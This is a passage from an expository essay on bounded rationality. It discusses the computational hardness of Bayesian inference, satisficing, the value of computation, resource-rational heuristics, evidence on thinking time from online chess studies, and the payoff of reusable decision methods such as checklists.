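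Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that Cooper's result holds because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Course notes from the University of Illinois give a small puzzle of the right kind. It asks whether four statements, W, X, Y and Z, can be true or false in a way that meets three conditions:

- X or Y or Z is true.
- X is true, or Y is false, or Z is false.
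- X or W or Y is true.

We can turn this puzzle into a network by flipping a fair coin for each statement to set it true or false, and adding variables that record whether the conditions hold. Of the 16 ways the coins can land, 11 meet all three conditions, so the probability of meeting all three is 11/16. A puzzle has a solution if and only if this probability is above zero. Anyone who could always calculate it quickly could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, including those with 300 statements and 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

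Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that finding a rough answer can be just as hard as finding an exact one. Their result applies whether the answer must be within a fixed distance of the true probability or within a fixed ratio of it. The distance has to be less than 50 percentage points, since always answering 50% gets that close.

A fast program that always estimated probabilities to within 40 percentage points could also solve these puzzles quickly. We would tell it that all of a puzzle's conditions hold and ask for the probability that statement X is true. Suppose the puzzle has a solution. If the program answers less than 50%, the true probability is below 90%, so X is false in at least one solution. If it answers 50% or more, X is true in at least one solution. We would fix X accordingly and ask about the next statement. After one question per statement, we would have a complete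 answer, which is easy to check. Programs that use random sampling have the same problem unless randomized methods can solve these puzzles quickly, which experts also doubt.

These theorems are about the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that exact methods run much faster on some classes of network. The doctor's network of one disease and 29 symptoms is easy because it only requires multiplying the figures for each symptom. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) also gives a fast method for approximating the answer in networks without extreme probabilities. Logic puzzles need probabilities of 0 and 1, or very close to them, but a mammogram's 80% detection rate is far from either.

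The theorems don't justify skipping the mammogram calculation. They do mean that people can't guarantee they will be able to work out what follows from every set of assumptions they write down. They may have to rely on a shortcut even when their list of assumptions is perfect.

### What a calculation is worth

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people cope with such limits by satisficing. A person who satisfices sets an aspiration level, a standard for what would be good enough, and takes the first option that meets it. The person raises the standard if good options turn up easily and lowers it if none turns up.

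Someone looking for a flat can use this method without comparing every flat in the city. Suppose that flats are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 and that each viewing takes 2 points of effort. With an aspiration level of 50, the person views two flats on average and ends up with one that scores about 75, or a net score of 71 after subtracting the effort. With a level of 95, the flat scores about 97.5, but finding it takes 20 viewings on average, so the net score is 57.5. The best level is 80, which gives a net score of 80. Simon argued that people can do reasonably well by adjusting their level as they go, without knowing the figures needed to calculate the best one.

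The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes satisficing as a proposal to change the standard of good reasoning, and the heuristics-and-biases programme as work on how people fail to meet the existing standard. I. J. Good proposed a smaller change. He distinguished ordinary rationality, choosing whatever has the highest expected value, from "Type II rationality", which also subtracts the cost of thinking. This is consistent with his claim that it is irrational to ignore observations already on record, because he assumed that the cost of using them was negligible.

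Good's idea leads to a simple sum. If calculating raises the chance of a right choice, its net value is:

(chance with calculation − chance without) × amount at stake − cost of calculating

The amount at stake is the difference in value between a right choice and a wrong one. Suppose calculating raises the chance of a right choice from 70% to 80% and takes effort worth 4 units of value.

| | 100 at stake | 30 at stake |
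|---|---|---|
| Expected value without calculating | 70 | 21 |
| Expected value with calculating | 80 | 24 |
| Gain | 10 | 3 |
| Gain after the cost of 4 | 6 | −1 |

The same calculation is worth doing in the first case but not in the second, and the break-even stake is 40. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed this idea in the 1990s, calling it rational metareasoning, and they call the expected gain from a calculation the value of computation. If no possible result would change the choice, the calculation has no value for that choice.

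Several calculations can also be worth more together than separately, so the value of one depends on what the person will work out next. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) accounts for this in its definitions. Suppose option A looks better than option B by 5 units, and two checks could each raise the estimate for B by 3. Neither check can change the choice by itself, so a person who values them one at a time will do neither. But if both checks raise the estimate, B looks better by 1.

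### Deciding whether to calculate

To apply this sum, the person has to know that calculating would raise the chance of a right choice from 70% to 80%. Estimating that takes thought, so the person could ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. The economist Barton Lipman drew attention to this problem in 1991. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2023) summarises it by saying that it seems inconsistent to suppose that people can't find the best action but can find the best way of deciding.

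One solution is a fixed policy, such as always calculating. Suppose the two cases in the table are equally common. Someone who always calculates gains 6 units half the time and loses 1 the other half, an average of 2.5. Someone who could tell the cases apart effortlessly would calculate only when 100 was at stake, and would average 3. Knowing which case applies is therefore worth at most half a unit per decision. If the effort of finding out outweighs that, the person should calculate every time.

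Habits can also end the regress. A chess player who has often lost after moving too fast in a certain kind of position learns to slow down there, without estimating what the extra thought is worth. A person with an aspiration level ends the regress differently, by stopping once an option meets that level, without weighing whether another minute of thought would be worthwhile.

A policy, habit or standard does not guarantee the best use of time, and it is itself an assumption. But people can review it later, when they are under less pressure and have a record of how well it worked.

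### Heuristics as a good use of limited thought

Psychologists have used the same trade-off to explain how people actually think. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose treating human cognition as the best use of limited computational resources. A researcher who follows their method:

1. states the problem that some part of the mind has to solve;
2. proposes which operations the mind can use and what each one costs;
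3. works out which procedure gives the best results after subtracting the costs;
4. compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the second step if they don't match.

In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues define the best planning strategy as the one that maximises the expected value of the resulting plan minus a penalty for each mental operation used to make it.

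The theory's weak point is that researchers usually assume how much effort a calculation takes instead of measuring it. If they can choose that value after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost any behaviour look efficient. The theory is more convincing when it predicts behaviour in advance, or when someone measures the effort separately.

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, made predictions of this kind. They trained a neural network on many problems in which it had to choose the better of two options from several numerical facts, and then learned which was better. They limited its computational resources and didn't build in any heuristics. The strategy it learned depended on what it knew beforehand:

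| What the network knew | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Which facts matter most, but not by how much | Decide on the most important fact alone |
| That every fact counts in an option's favour | Give all the facts equal weight |
| Neither | Give each fact its own weight |

In three experiments, most people used the strategy the model predicted for the knowledge they had. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people use such rules. The limit on computation also seems to matter. In tests by Parpart and colleagues, which had no such limit, regression predicted better than equal weights once the researchers supplied the direction of each fact.

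Binz and colleagues also review evidence suggesting that people simplify more when thinking takes more effort. In one 2003 experiment, 72% of participants appeared to use take-the-best when they had to hold a lot in memory, compared with 56% when they did not. A heuristic may be worth using even when thinking takes no effort, because ignoring information can sometimes improve predictions.

### Can people find the right heuristic?

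A heuristic saves effort only if it suits the situation, and someone has to find one that does. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) argued that this search can be intractable, and *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) extended the argument. Both papers challenge the theory that evolution and learning have given people an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules and the ability to pick the right one.

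Rich and colleagues model each situation as a list of events that are present or absent, in which only some actions are satisfactory. A toolbox contains several short checklists, each of which goes through events in order and picks an action at the first match. Another checklist of the same type selects which one to use. Following the checklists is easy, but Rich and colleagues prove that finding a toolbox that works acceptably often is intractable in general, whether by evolution, learning or a mixture of the two. The search remained intractable under several assumptions that might have made it easier, such as letting the toolbox evolve along with its environment.

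A computer can try all 5,814 ways to choose and order three of the San Diego hospital's 19 measurements in moments, but the search grows to about 122 quadrillion orderings when all 19 are used.

This weakens the common argument that people must use heuristics because Bayesian calculation is intractable. Both theories now have to explain how people manage a task that is intractable in general. Rich and colleagues conclude only that the toolbox theory is missing an important part, not that it is false.

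Their proof, like Cooper's theorem, concerns a method that has to work in every environment. Binz and colleagues' network found suitable heuristics, but for one fairly simple kind of problem and after a great deal of practice. A person can also copy a rule that someone else has found. The proof is most worrying for someone who faces a new kind of situation alone and has to pick a shortcut without feedback.

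### Thinking time in online chess

Online chess is a good setting for testing whether people spend time thinking where it helps. Each player has a clock and loses if it runs out, so time spent on one move is unavailable for later ones. The website Lichess records the time of every move, and a chess program can estimate how good each move was.

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games. For each position, they had the program Stockfish choose a move after looking one step ahead and again after looking 15 steps ahead. They measured the benefit of thinking as how much the second choice improved the player's chance of winning compared with the first, ignoring the time left on the clocks. If both choices were the same, the benefit was zero.

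Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, under all 11 sets of time limits. When the benefit rose from zero to 0.4, a large difference in the chance of winning, average thinking time rose by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time modestly more.

Players couldn't know the benefit of thinking before they had done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player might expect, given how uncertain the first impressions of the leading moves were. This estimate predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players spent longer on positions where these impressions were uncertain, even when deeper search would only have confirmed their first choice.

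The study also measured separately how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players with different amounts of time left went on to win. A policy that weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking would produce a similar overall pattern. Within a game, though, it would have players speed up steadily as their clocks ran down, whereas people moved slowest in the middle. Players may also take longer in positions where thought helps just because those positions are harder, and Russek and colleagues don't claim that players estimate the benefit at all.

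Howard asked a stricter question, whether players spend the right amount of time on each move. If they do, the last second spent on a move should raise the chance of winning as much as losing that second from the clock lowers it. Howard used about 68 million Lichess moves from April 2017. To measure the benefit of extra time, he compared moves that the same player made at the same turn and in similarly good positions, but under different time limits.

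For the strongest fifth of players, Howard could not detect a difference at any time limit between the value of using the last second on a move and the value of saving it for later. Weaker players thought too long in fast games, and players in general thought too long when their clocks were low. In 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games, the last second spent on a move helped only about half as much as saving it would have. Howard roughly estimates that players in these games took 40% too long over their moves, although the five-minute result could be due to chance because he made many comparisons.

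In one-minute chess games, Lichess beeps when a player has ten seconds left. After the beep, players moved faster and made larger mistakes. Howard thinks speeding up helped them, because the time saved was worth more than the better moves they gave up, but he can't rule out that they sped up too much. Better timing would not have made weak players strong, since the weakest fifth made bigger mistakes in 15-minute games than the strongest fifth did in 30-second games.

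Some of the extra thought may help players later. Schut, Russek and colleagues report in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* that players who think longer learn more. Howard's answer to this kind of objection is that players can study their games afterwards, without a clock.

### Close calls

People also spend a lot of time on choices between nearly equal options. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, asked people to make 27 choices between rewards at different times. A model that predicts slower decisions when the options are closer in value explained 54% of the variation in average decision time. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that, in a sample of about 3,300 moves, fairly strong players thought longest when the best two moves differed by about a tenth of a pawn.

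Thinking for a long time about a close choice can be sensible, because people can't tell that two options are nearly equal until they have thought about them. Once they know this, more thought helps little, since either option will do. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, found that people spent too long on such choices and too little time on those where one option was worth much more. They did better when the experimenters cut them off after a certain time. A person can set a similar limit by deciding beforehand to toss a coin if two options still look equal after ten minutes.

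### Spreading the cost

So far the sums have charged the whole cost of a calculation to one decision. Someone who writes a method down can use it again, and so can other people. Over n decisions, its net value is:

n × (gain per use − cost per use) − cost of building it

Suppose a team spends 3,000 units of effort building a checklist, and each use takes another half unit. The checklist raises the chance of a right choice from 70% to 80%. If a right choice is worth 30 units more than a wrong one, each use gains 3 units on average, or 2.5 after subtracting the effort of using it. The team therefore recovers the 3,000 units after 1,200 uses, whether one hospital sees all 1,200 patients or a hundred hospitals see 12 each. Building the checklist for a single patient would take 3,000 units of effort for an average gain of 3.

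For the mammogram calculation, researchers spent years measuring how common breast cancer is and how often the test is wrong, and any doctor can now use their figures. A clinic can work out the answer of 7.8% once and print it on a card, so the doctor only has to check whether the figures apply to each new patient. Similarly, a hospital can search thousands of possible checklists in advance so that the doctor at the bedside has to ask only three questions.

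Expertise also takes effort to build but can then be used many times. A fire commander's quick decision draws on decades of experience that also guided decisions at many earlier fires. But this experience is much harder to copy than a written rule. Each new commander has to build up most of it again, unless researchers can turn it into a list of cues, as they did with the neonatal nurses.

Sharing a method also spreads its mistakes. If a cut-off on the checklist is wrong, it is wrong for all 1,200 patients, whereas doctors who rely on their own judgement will at least make different errors. But a flaw that affects many patients is worth more effort to find. Keeping the method up to date also takes work.

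Building a new model for a one-off decision can be worthwhile if the stakes are high enough and there is time. A government choosing where to put a dam might reasonably spend a year on the calculations. When a choice is urgent and unfamiliar, the benefit to that one decision has to outweigh all the work of a new analysis and any harm caused by the delay. A doctor facing such a choice can still use figures and rules that other people have already worked out, but has little reason to build a new model.
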